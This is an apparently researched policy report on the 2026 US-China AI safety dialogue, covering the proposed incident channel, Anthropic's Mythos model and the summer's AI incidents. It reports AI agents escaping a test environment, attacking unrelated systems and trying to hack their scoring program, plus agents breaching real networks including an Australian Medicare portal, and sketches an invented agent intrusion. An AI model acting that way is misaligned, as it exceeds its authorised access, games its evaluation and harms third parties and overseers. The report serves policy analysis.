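Neither government's September announcement gave a day for the next exchange. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *When will the China-US AI dialogue hold its first meeting?*

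Bessent gave the clearest preview on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" in consultations with China at APEC* (2026) took Bessent to mean that the Americans would hold consultations on AI while in Shenzhen. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange.

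As of 6 December, there appears to be no public record that the session took place, and no published list of participants or results. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention a session or the incident channel. It reports that the two countries will draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which might or might not include AI.

The silence could mean that officials met privately, that they discussed AI in Shenzhen and counted that as the promised exchange, or that they missed the date. A full private session seems the least likely, because China's commerce ministry would probably have mentioned a formal round on AI unless one side had asked for secrecy. The ministry announced the New York talks within days. On 19 November, according to Ng, it announced that a new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting, a video call about tariffs, six days earlier, and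 that a working group on agriculture would meet soon.

A conversation in Shenzhen is more plausible, because Bessent had said he wanted one and claimed on his return that there was an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. But neither government has said that this conversation was the November exchange. The September round of the dialogue therefore took place, but the second remains unconfirmed.

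### What the dialogue is supposed to cover

The only description of the subject that both governments have published is the "risks and benefits" of AI. Most of the detail comes from Bessent. In the November speech, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list these areas of work, according to EconoTimes.

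After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian gave a Chinese version of the agenda with three items: a shared system for classifying and grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI within wider exchanges that would give more countries a say. Incident reporting is the only item that clearly appears on both lists. The account is not the Chinese government, but it had spoken to Chinese negotiators, so its list is a reasonable guide to what they were thinking about.

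Testing before release means checking, for example, whether a new model can break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon. Comparing test methods can reveal what a government fears and what it has found. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a process for measuring the hacking abilities of new models, and the measurements are classified because they could reveal secrets about American cyber operations, according to Asia Society. American officials are very unlikely to share them with China. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

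Asia Society sees nuclear and biological dangers as easier topics to start with than hacking. Neither government wants a terrorist group to learn how to build nuclear or biological weapons, and a Chinese government framework on AI risk lists the same dangers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so the Americans have some experience. Hacking is harder to discuss because each country accuses the other of doing it.

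Bessent's unconfirmed claim about military decisions may have come from his second item, human judgment. If so, American officials had at least prepared the subject before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

In May, Bessent said the purpose of the talks was to prevent misuse by non-state actors, and in September Xi also called for preventing misuse. The subject is attractive because both governments would be acting against somebody else. It also soon raises the question of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, and no government can recall copies that people already have. According to Quartz, officials in Washington were considering in July whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to their most capable ones. Brookings' *How the US and China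 can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the questions the two governments need to address to put the talks on the right path.

### Why economic officials are in charge

White House security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva talks in 2024. In 2026 the US Treasury leads, opposite a Chinese vice premier who handles trade. On the Chinese side, the commerce ministry has done most of the talking since September and the finance ministry has had little visible role, so the common description of finance ministries taking over AI safety is only half right. Mao's answer in October suggests that the foreign ministry no longer runs the dialogue.

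The main reason is that the dialogue grew out of the trade talks. Trump had given Bessent authority over those talks, and Bessent had a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society. The subject also overlaps somewhat with the Treasury's work, since an AI system that is good at hacking could attack banks and payment systems.

The best argument for this arrangement is that Bessent can reach the president and that Vice Premier He can speak for China's leadership. Trade also gives them a reason to keep meeting. Their trade consultations had reached an eighth round by September, while the Geneva dialogue met only once. If trade negotiators already meet every few weeks, they can add AI to the agenda without both governments having to approve a new forum each time.

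The argument against giving the Treasury this role is that it knows little about AI models. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who can test a model have little power over decisions, which are made by officials who cannot test it. Most of the American government's testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department that has no power to regulate. CAISI is also politically weak. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate CAISI with the NSA and every other agency that wanted to take part. Asia Society finds a similar gap in China, where no body clearly has the power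 to evaluate the most advanced models.

Singer blamed the mismatch in Geneva between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Asia Society argues instead that neither side sent institutions with both technical skill and authority over advanced models. The accounts are compatible, because an American expert could understand a model and still have no say over whether a company released it.

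The State Department's arms control bureau could have led the talks instead. Asia Society calls it the natural choice for the arms control side of the subject but doubts that arms control would suit talks about testing and releasing commercial products. Moving the talks there would also separate them from chip sales, which the Americans refused to discuss in Geneva. The same negotiators now handle both tariffs and AI, so they will find it harder to keep chips out of the talks.

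The Treasury was a sensible choice to start the talks, since Bessent could agree with Vice Premier He that a channel should exist. But it would be a poor choice to continue leading them, because deciding what kind of model failure should trigger an alert is a technical job. Neither government has said publicly which experts will do it.

### What the incident channel is

Nothing in the published texts indicates that Trump and Xi would use the channel themselves, although some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", which suggests two leaders talking during a crisis. The channel is also separate from military crisis communications, which the two governments agreed at the same summit to work on faster, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

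American descriptions of the channel's scope have changed. In New York, Bessent proposed notification of AI incidents that affect national security. The September texts refer to AI incidents of any kind. By November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent was describing a channel for each government to promptly warn the other about serious incidents with its own models. The wording agreed in September is broader and would also let a country harmed by an incident ask what had happened.

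Four practical questions remain open:

- Threshold: neither government has said how serious an incident has to be. Yuyuan Tantian thought that the two sides first had to agree on what a major risk is and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- Staffing: neither has named an office or said whether anyone would be on duty at night.
- Duty to report: the governments agreed to establish a channel, which is not the same as agreeing to use it. There is no published deadline or penalty.
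- Duty to reply: neither has promised to acknowledge an alert, answer questions or do anything afterwards.

Chinese negotiators may want firmer rules than the Americans have described. Yuyuan Tantian argued that the channel needed more than a verbal promise, and that the two countries had to agree on what to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also said the alerts should form a record of cases that would help both countries learn how the risks were changing. Bessent has spoken only of prompt warnings. Either government might prefer to keep its discretion, because a strict duty to report would require it to tell a rival about its own companies' worst mistakes.

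### An invented example

Suppose that on a Friday evening an American company tests an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, on a hacking exercise. A mistake in the setup leaves the agent connected to the internet. It breaks into the network of a shipping firm in Ningbo, China, copies customer records and disables the booking system. This is plausible, because in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reported.

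The shipping firm will probably notice first, because its customers cannot book. Its engineers will trace the intrusion to American computers, but they cannot tell from what they see that no human ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China has given the same warning. In the September agreement, the two governments recognise in principle that they should talk about AI incidents. The agreement does not cover how either government would find out about an incident, or require companies to keep the logs that would show what an agent had done.

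On Saturday morning the American company realises from its logs what has happened. The published terms of the channel do not require it to tell anyone, because they concern only the two governments. Five leading developers have voluntary arrangements that let CAISI test their models. The June executive order is also voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and may not cover a model still in internal testing. Other American laws might require the company to report the break-in to some authority, but no public document connects those laws to the channel. The company's lawyers might well advise it to say nothing until they know whether the company has broken Chinese law.

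If the company calls CAISI on Sunday anyway, somebody still has to tell the Treasury, because CAISI understands the agent but does not run the channel. The Treasury then has to decide whether one firm's lost bookings are "serious". Under the proposal made in New York, they might not be, unless the firm also carried military cargo. Under Bessent's November description, the United States would have to give notice quickly, since the model is American, but it is unclear whether that means two hours or two weeks, or who would approve the message.

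Officials would also have to choose what to put in an alert. A useful one would identify the shipping firm and the software flaw that let the agent in, so that Chinese engineers could fix the flaw. But the NSA uses such flaws to spy, as well as defending American networks against them, and might object to revealing one. The published texts do not specify what an alert must contain, so the United States could keep its promise by sending a message saying only that an incident had occurred.

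The alert reaches Beijing on Monday. China has agreed to a channel, so somebody there should receive it, but it is unclear whether that would be Vice Premier He's trade team, the commerce ministry or the internet regulator. By then the shipping firm may have gone to the police, and the Ministry of State Security may have opened a case against American hackers. Whoever receives the message has to persuade the investigators that the intrusion was an accident. The investigators would have reason to doubt it, because an American spy agency caught hacking would give the same excuse, and in May Trump had said of Chinese hacking that "what they do, we do too".

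The United States could support its account by sharing the agent's logs, and China could reply with what its engineers had found, but neither has promised to. Nor has China promised to delay retaliation while it checks. An alert that arrived on Saturday, before the Chinese had traced the intrusion, would be much easier to believe than one sent after Beijing had complained. If the company had kept quiet, the Chinese government could still use the channel to ask about the break-in, but the published texts do not require Washington to investigate or answer.

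## The view that Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the talks

Mythos is the best-supported explanation for why AI safety was on the agenda in May 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and the US Treasury secretary met bank chiefs about it the same day. Within three weeks, a Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety. The evidence that Mythos influenced Beijing is weaker. A summit was coming anyway, and OpenAI had a comparable model by early May, so Mythos probably affected when the subject came up more than whether it would.

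### What Mythos could do

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker break in, steal data or crash a machine. Many go unnoticed for years because few people are skilled enough to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of a machine.

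Those are the company's own results, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

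AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that people in industry and government saw Mythos as an "unprecedented cyberweapon", which is a much stronger claim than AISI's.

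Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Other companies were working on the same skills, so officials had reason to expect more models like it, including Chinese ones.

### Why Anthropic limited access, and why banks worried

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public sale and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and progress was limited by how fast people could check, report and repair them.

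Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury on 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than "summons" suggests. But the failure of any of the invited banks could threaten the wider financial system.

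The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the warning was about the financial system and had nothing to do with that dispute. This makes it hard to dismiss the meeting as politics, as does the fact that the Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks about Mythos the same week.

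None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to banks, though one, in a web browser, would have let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The larger worry was that banks, power grids and hospitals depend on the same software, so an attacker can use a single flaw against many of them.

China's banks and utilities run some of the same software. Laurie Chen of Reuters wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that China's exclusion from the preview had raised concerns that bad actors could use such technology against Chinese software and financial systems. Chinese engineers can install Linux patches like anyone else, but they could not use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws. Attackers can also use a published patch to learn where to look on machines that don't have it yet.

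### From the preview to the summit

The main events before the Beijing summit ran as follows:

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview. Bessent and Powell meet the banks.
- 10 April: Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, tells Fox News that there is "definitely a sense of urgency".
- 24 April: a Treasury official tells reporters that AI will be on the summit agenda, including safety and threats from non-state actors, according to Geopolitechs.
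- Late April: the White House's cyber office holds two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the dangers of advanced models, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported. White House officials also brief Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for oversight.
- 4 May: The New York Times reports that the administration is considering an executive order on reviewing new models before their release.
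- 5 May: the Commerce Department announces that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI will let its testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release.
- 6 May: The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are weighing regular talks on AI. Hassett says that future models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug".
- 7 May: China's foreign ministry, asked about the report, replies that it has no information.

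The report of 6 May attracted the most attention, but the subject was on the agenda almost two weeks earlier. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) gives some support for the earlier date. The three American researchers, two of them former officials, were in China from 22 to 28 April to discuss loss of control over AI. They wrote that a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent, published during their visit, confirmed that AI would be on the agenda.

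The earlier date also means that the Treasury had put AI on the summit agenda before the Commerce Department announced its new testing agreements and while the executive order was still under discussion. This differs from the usual account, in which Washington first accepted the need for safety rules at home and then took the idea to Beijing. Bessent's worry about banks explains that order of events better than a general shift towards AI safety does.

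The Treasury official's statement came seventeen days after Mythos was announced. The administration had shown little interest in such talks for more than a year, so the timing is strong evidence that Mythos mattered, but it is not proof, because some of what followed was already under way. AFP's *Xi’s ‘blunt’ warning to Trump on Taiwan exposes profound risks* (2026) noted that the war with Iran had delayed Trump's trip, so the two governments had planned a summit before Mythos appeared. Bessent also already had a channel to Beijing. A photograph with Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) shows him in Paris on 16 March, after two days of meetings with a Chinese delegation.

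Bessent may also have been worried about AI before April. According to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, dangers to the systems that move money between banks helped start his concern, and models such as Mythos then "ramped up the pressure". The cyber office's plan for testing models used by government was also in the works before Mythos, according to one of Axios' two sources on the plan. That plan was domestic, so it doesn't show that anyone had intended to raise AI safety with China, but it does suggest that Mythos sped up a change some officials already wanted.

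### Who attributes the talks to Mythos

The only people linking Mythos to the talks who could know first-hand are serving officials, whom the press did not name. The *Los Angeles Times*, citing officials, described the discussions about an emergency channel as "prompted by shared alarm in Beijing and Washington" over Mythos, but it is unclear whether the officials or the newspaper supplied that reason. White House officials were a little plainer with Chen. They acknowledged that systems like Mythos made a channel with China essential to avoid conflicts over their use. That explains why a channel is needed, but not how it got onto the agenda.

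Julian Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that the administration's change "appears directly tied" to Mythos, and said it began when Anthropic started briefing people on what the model could do. Jake Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". Both know how officials prepare for a summit, but neither was involved in this one. They had also pressed for AI talks under Biden, so they have reason to favor an account in which events forced their successors to agree with them.

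Reporters mostly credited Mythos with a change in domestic policy rather than with the talks. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* called it the first model to trigger panic. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, wrote that concerns about it were driving the administration's reversal on oversight. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Casey Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, explained why officials might now review models before release: "What changed? Mythos." The column does not mention the talks with China.

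These reports therefore don't explain why fear of an American model would lead the government to talk to China, when it could simply have restricted that model. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, gave the most likely reason. He told Fox Business that the "real issue" was that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within about six months, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Sacks concluded that America should strengthen its defences, but his forecast is also a reason to talk to Beijing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind, and CAISI judged that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the best American ones.

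Geopolitechs argued that if Washington made American companies wait for safety reviews, Chinese companies would catch up unless Beijing imposed reviews too. It also argued that if Washington kept a dangerous model from criminals but a Chinese company released a similar one, the criminals would use that one. Both problems existed in theory before April, but Mythos made them urgent by showing that the capability already existed.

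Bessent gave CNBC another explanation on the first day of the summit, saying that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This explanation flatters Bessent's side and covers only China's motives. It is also compatible with the Mythos explanation, since the model was the newest evidence of the American lead.

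Officials might prefer a dramatic explanation for the talks, because members of the administration had mocked AI safety a year earlier and it is more comfortable to say that the technology changed than to admit a misjudgement. This is a good reason to discount what they said in May, but it applies much less to what Bessent did on 7 April, before there were any talks with China to explain.

### What would have happened without it

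AI models were improving rapidly at hacking before Mythos. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, as a notable jump. Mythos then beat AISI's trend by a wide margin, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Axios said in early May matched Mythos' capabilities.

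Without Mythos, then, officials would have had a similar model to worry about roughly a month later. If that model had simply gone on sale, it might have caused less alarm, at least until somebody used it in a serious attack. Opus 4.6 is not known to have led to an emergency meeting with bank chiefs. Mythos did, partly because Anthropic briefed the government and then said publicly that the model was too dangerous to release.

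The month mattered because, if the alarm had started in early May, officials would have had about a week before the summit to add a new subject to an agenda that usually takes much longer to prepare. Trump and Xi could still have discussed AI chips and China's alleged copying of American models, but safety would probably have waited until September. The delay to Trump's trip may also have helped to get safety onto the agenda, since the leaders might otherwise have met before Anthropic announced the model.

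### Washington more than Beijing

Most of the evidence is about Washington. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that he thought the Americans were pushing the subject, but stressed that he had no inside information. People who dealt with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy had given him conflicting accounts of how officials there saw Mythos. Some described officials who considered it one more hacking tool they could manage. Others described officials who were "pretty shook" and wanted to talk.

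There are other signs that the model made an impression in China. State media were sceptical at first but later wrote of its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to *MAD problem*, a magazine article on the two countries' shared fear of AI. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the *Los Angeles Times* that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". But his remark is not evidence that Beijing wanted safety talks, because engineers who despair of catching up, and their government, may want more chips instead.

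China's exclusion from Mythos could have made its government more or less willing to talk. Semafor summarised a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused in April to give Beijing access. Semafor later identified the party refused as a Chinese think tank, which makes the refusal less of a rebuff to the Chinese state, although Chinese think tanks often work closely with the government. The refusal was to be expected, because in its announcement Anthropic had listed China among the states behind cyberattacks and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

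A government shut out of a dangerous technology has reason to ask its owner for talks, if only to learn more about it. It also has reason to see the owner's safety concerns as an excuse for withholding it. Chen reported that IDC China, a market research firm, had warned that exclusion could deepen a "generational gap" between Chinese and Western cyber defences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told her that common ground was hard to find when one side wanted to contain the technology and the other regarded containment as an attack. In July MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, advised the Americans not to negotiate over access to their models at all.

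Chen's report that China had suggested a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min is the best evidence that Beijing was more than a passive partner. The report rests on one source briefed on China's approach, and it does not establish which side acted first. China could have proposed the format after the Americans proposed the subject, which would fit Sheehan's reading.

Geopolitechs describes unofficial exchanges at which Chinese experts were still mainly interested in chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some asked why a country so worried about its own models did not slow down first. No Chinese official appears to have publicly named Mythos as a reason for the talks, though officials would be unlikely to admit that an American product had frightened them. The *Los Angeles Times* description of "shared alarm" is therefore well supported for Washington but only plausible for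 Beijing, where Mythos may simply have made officials more willing to accept an American request.

### How far Washington really changed

The change on the American side affected what officials said and did in April and May, but they could not agree on what should follow from it. Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, quickly played down Hassett's comparison with drug approval, and within days Hassett told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". The government took down CAISI's web page about the new testing agreements within days of putting it up, and gave the centre's staff no explanation, according to Axios.

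Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who saw "less of a major policy shift than an internal debate". A former Commerce Department staffer told Axios that officials seemed to have been "spooked with Mythos", but asked what they were doing that was new.

The executive order took another month. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reported that the White House delayed it again on 21 May, a week after the Beijing summit. Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the slow progress and thought a top White House cyber official was not moving fast enough on Mythos. The order came on 2 June, with its voluntary review period reportedly cut from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s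 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration took a much harder line and barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, lost it within days of receiving the offer. On 26 June the administration let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. Fable 5, which Anthropic said had stronger safeguards, was available to the public worldwide the following day.

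The White House had shifted about as much on the original Mythos preview. In early May it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer. A month later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations after several weeks of work with the government and others.

Officials kept intervening through these reversals because they still worried about what the models could do. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, reportedly at the government's request. But fear of Mythos also led the administration to ban foreign users and shut out America's allies, which suggests that it did not lead naturally to talks with China. For the fear to produce a dialogue with Beijing, someone had to prefer talking. Bessent was the official most worried about the banks, and he was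 already negotiating with the Chinese.

The reversals probably also made the Americans harder to believe. Geopolitechs had reported before the summit that many Chinese observers doubted any American commitment on AI would last and expected Congress or a later president to undo it. In June the administration reversed its own decision in less than three weeks.

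## The view that AI incidents and company warnings prompted the September agreement

The AI accidents of summer 2026, and the warnings from AI companies that followed, may have shaped the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, but they did not cause the talks. In May, before any of these accidents became public, the two governments had already agreed to talk and officials were discussing an emergency channel. No official on either side appears to have named an incident as the reason for the channel. Treasury Secretary Bessent came closest when he remarked on a Chinese model called Kimi, but he was explaining why Beijing had started to take AI seriously.

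### From criminals to accidents

In May Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. On Sunday 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He in New York, he announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. The September proposal dealt with what to do after an incident rather than who could get hold of a powerful model.

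An obvious explanation for the agreement is the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. The agents belonged to well-known companies that were testing them, so keeping models away from criminals would not have prevented the break-ins. A quick warning from one government to the other might at least limit the damage.

But the two governments' concerns changed less than this suggests. Accidents were not a new subject in September, although they had become more prominent since May. In early May, the Wall Street Journal's report on the planned talks listed models that behave unexpectedly among the likely subjects. On 12 May, Axios wrote that both countries had an interest in preventing each other from "letting rogue systems into the wild". Non-state actors also stayed on the agenda. Bessent said the September talks covered both uncontrolled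 AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological threats, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026).

### The incidents and when they became known

The most alarming incident happened in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A large group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked systems unrelated to their task, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). They also tried to hack the program scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The case was public by 26 August, when METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation.

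In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This incident illustrates the need for a channel better than any other that summer, because an American model entered a foreign government's system without that government knowing for months. It is a doubtful cause of the September proposal, though, because it is unclear whether Bessent or He had heard of it by 20 September.

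Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic described the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

American officials may have known about some of these cases before the public did, because the leading developers work with the government's testing centre. Chinese officials probably relied on what the companies and METR published, but they could still have read about Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests before the New York talks. Both governments could therefore have known about these incidents early enough to be influenced by them, though this is least certain for the Medicare breach.

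### The warnings

More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Pacing means slowing the technology enough for safety work to keep up. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the appeal to 28 July. IFP recommended using the talks with China to draft guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance.

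The warnings became much more prominent in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a series of posts accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building these systems believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026).

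On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

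OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed the same day. He also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, Gibson reported, and the company had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. In a post that month, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei, but Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, did not.

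On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met, Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council. Both described AI as a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules, according to Roytburg. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also addressed the Council, but he thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. He said that when Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so its staff used an open model from China instead.

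Governments therefore heard differing messages from the industry, and they had some reason to discount Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings. Trent argued that Anthropic talked about existential risk as marketing and that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already leading it. The warnings could be sincere and still serve the companies' interests. But OpenAI's delay of its own model had a commercial cost, which makes it harder to dismiss all the warnings as advertising.

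### Which warnings came early enough

ABC News wrote that the companies' remarks "helped set the stage" for the summit. They may have influenced the public mood, but several came too late to have prompted Bessent's proposal.

Bessent announced the proposal on 20 September, three days before the Security Council briefing. He spoke first, at least in public, though Roytburg's description of the proposal as similar to what Amodei had asked the Council for could suggest that Bessent took up Amodei's idea.

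The same problem affects OpenAI's call for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to "establish secure channels of communication" about threats and newly discovered weaknesses. Its wording is the closest match to what the two governments agreed. But ABC News reported on Tuesday 29 September that OpenAI had issued the statement "last week", which almost certainly places it after Bessent's announcement.

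That leaves the employees' appeal, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Altman's first response. The essay came only eight days before the proposal, but a Treasury secretary can add an item to a meeting in that time, especially if officials have already discussed it, so the essay could have had some effect. Company executives may also have made the same points privately much earlier, but there is no public evidence that such a conversation led to the channel.

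### What the companies asked for and what they got

The table compares the main requests with the results of the September summit. The requests attributed to Amodei come from the essay and the Security Council briefing.

| Request | Who made it | Result in September |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, shared reporting of AI incidents | Altman; Amodei, as a global alert system | A channel between two countries, with no published duty to use it |
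| Secure lines between governments and operators of critical infrastructure | OpenAI | A line between governments only |
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | No ban, though the talks covered biological threats |
| Ways for governments to verify each other's commitments | Amodei | None announced |
| Testing before release through a global standards body | Amodei | None announced; Bessent later expected to compare testing methods |
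| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | Amodei | None announced |

Only incident reporting appears clearly on both sides, and even there the governments agreed to less.

Washington and Beijing also began with the alerts, which came third in the order Amodei proposed at the Security Council. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as the ban on biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and the global alert system would follow. In the essay, according to Parekh, Amodei had called the weapons ban feasible and thought that international testing would be hard to enforce. A speed limit, modelled on the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles, was "just on the edge of possible", in Parekh's summary, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon. If Bessent had been working from Amodei's list,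 he would naturally have started with the ban.

Other parts of the plan would have been hard for Beijing to accept. Amodei wanted the United States to keep its lead by denying China advanced chips, and argued that democracies could slow down only as far as that lead allowed. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it, since a better model does not by itself give a country the factories, energy or drones to dominate anyone. Bessent's talks in New York left out export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

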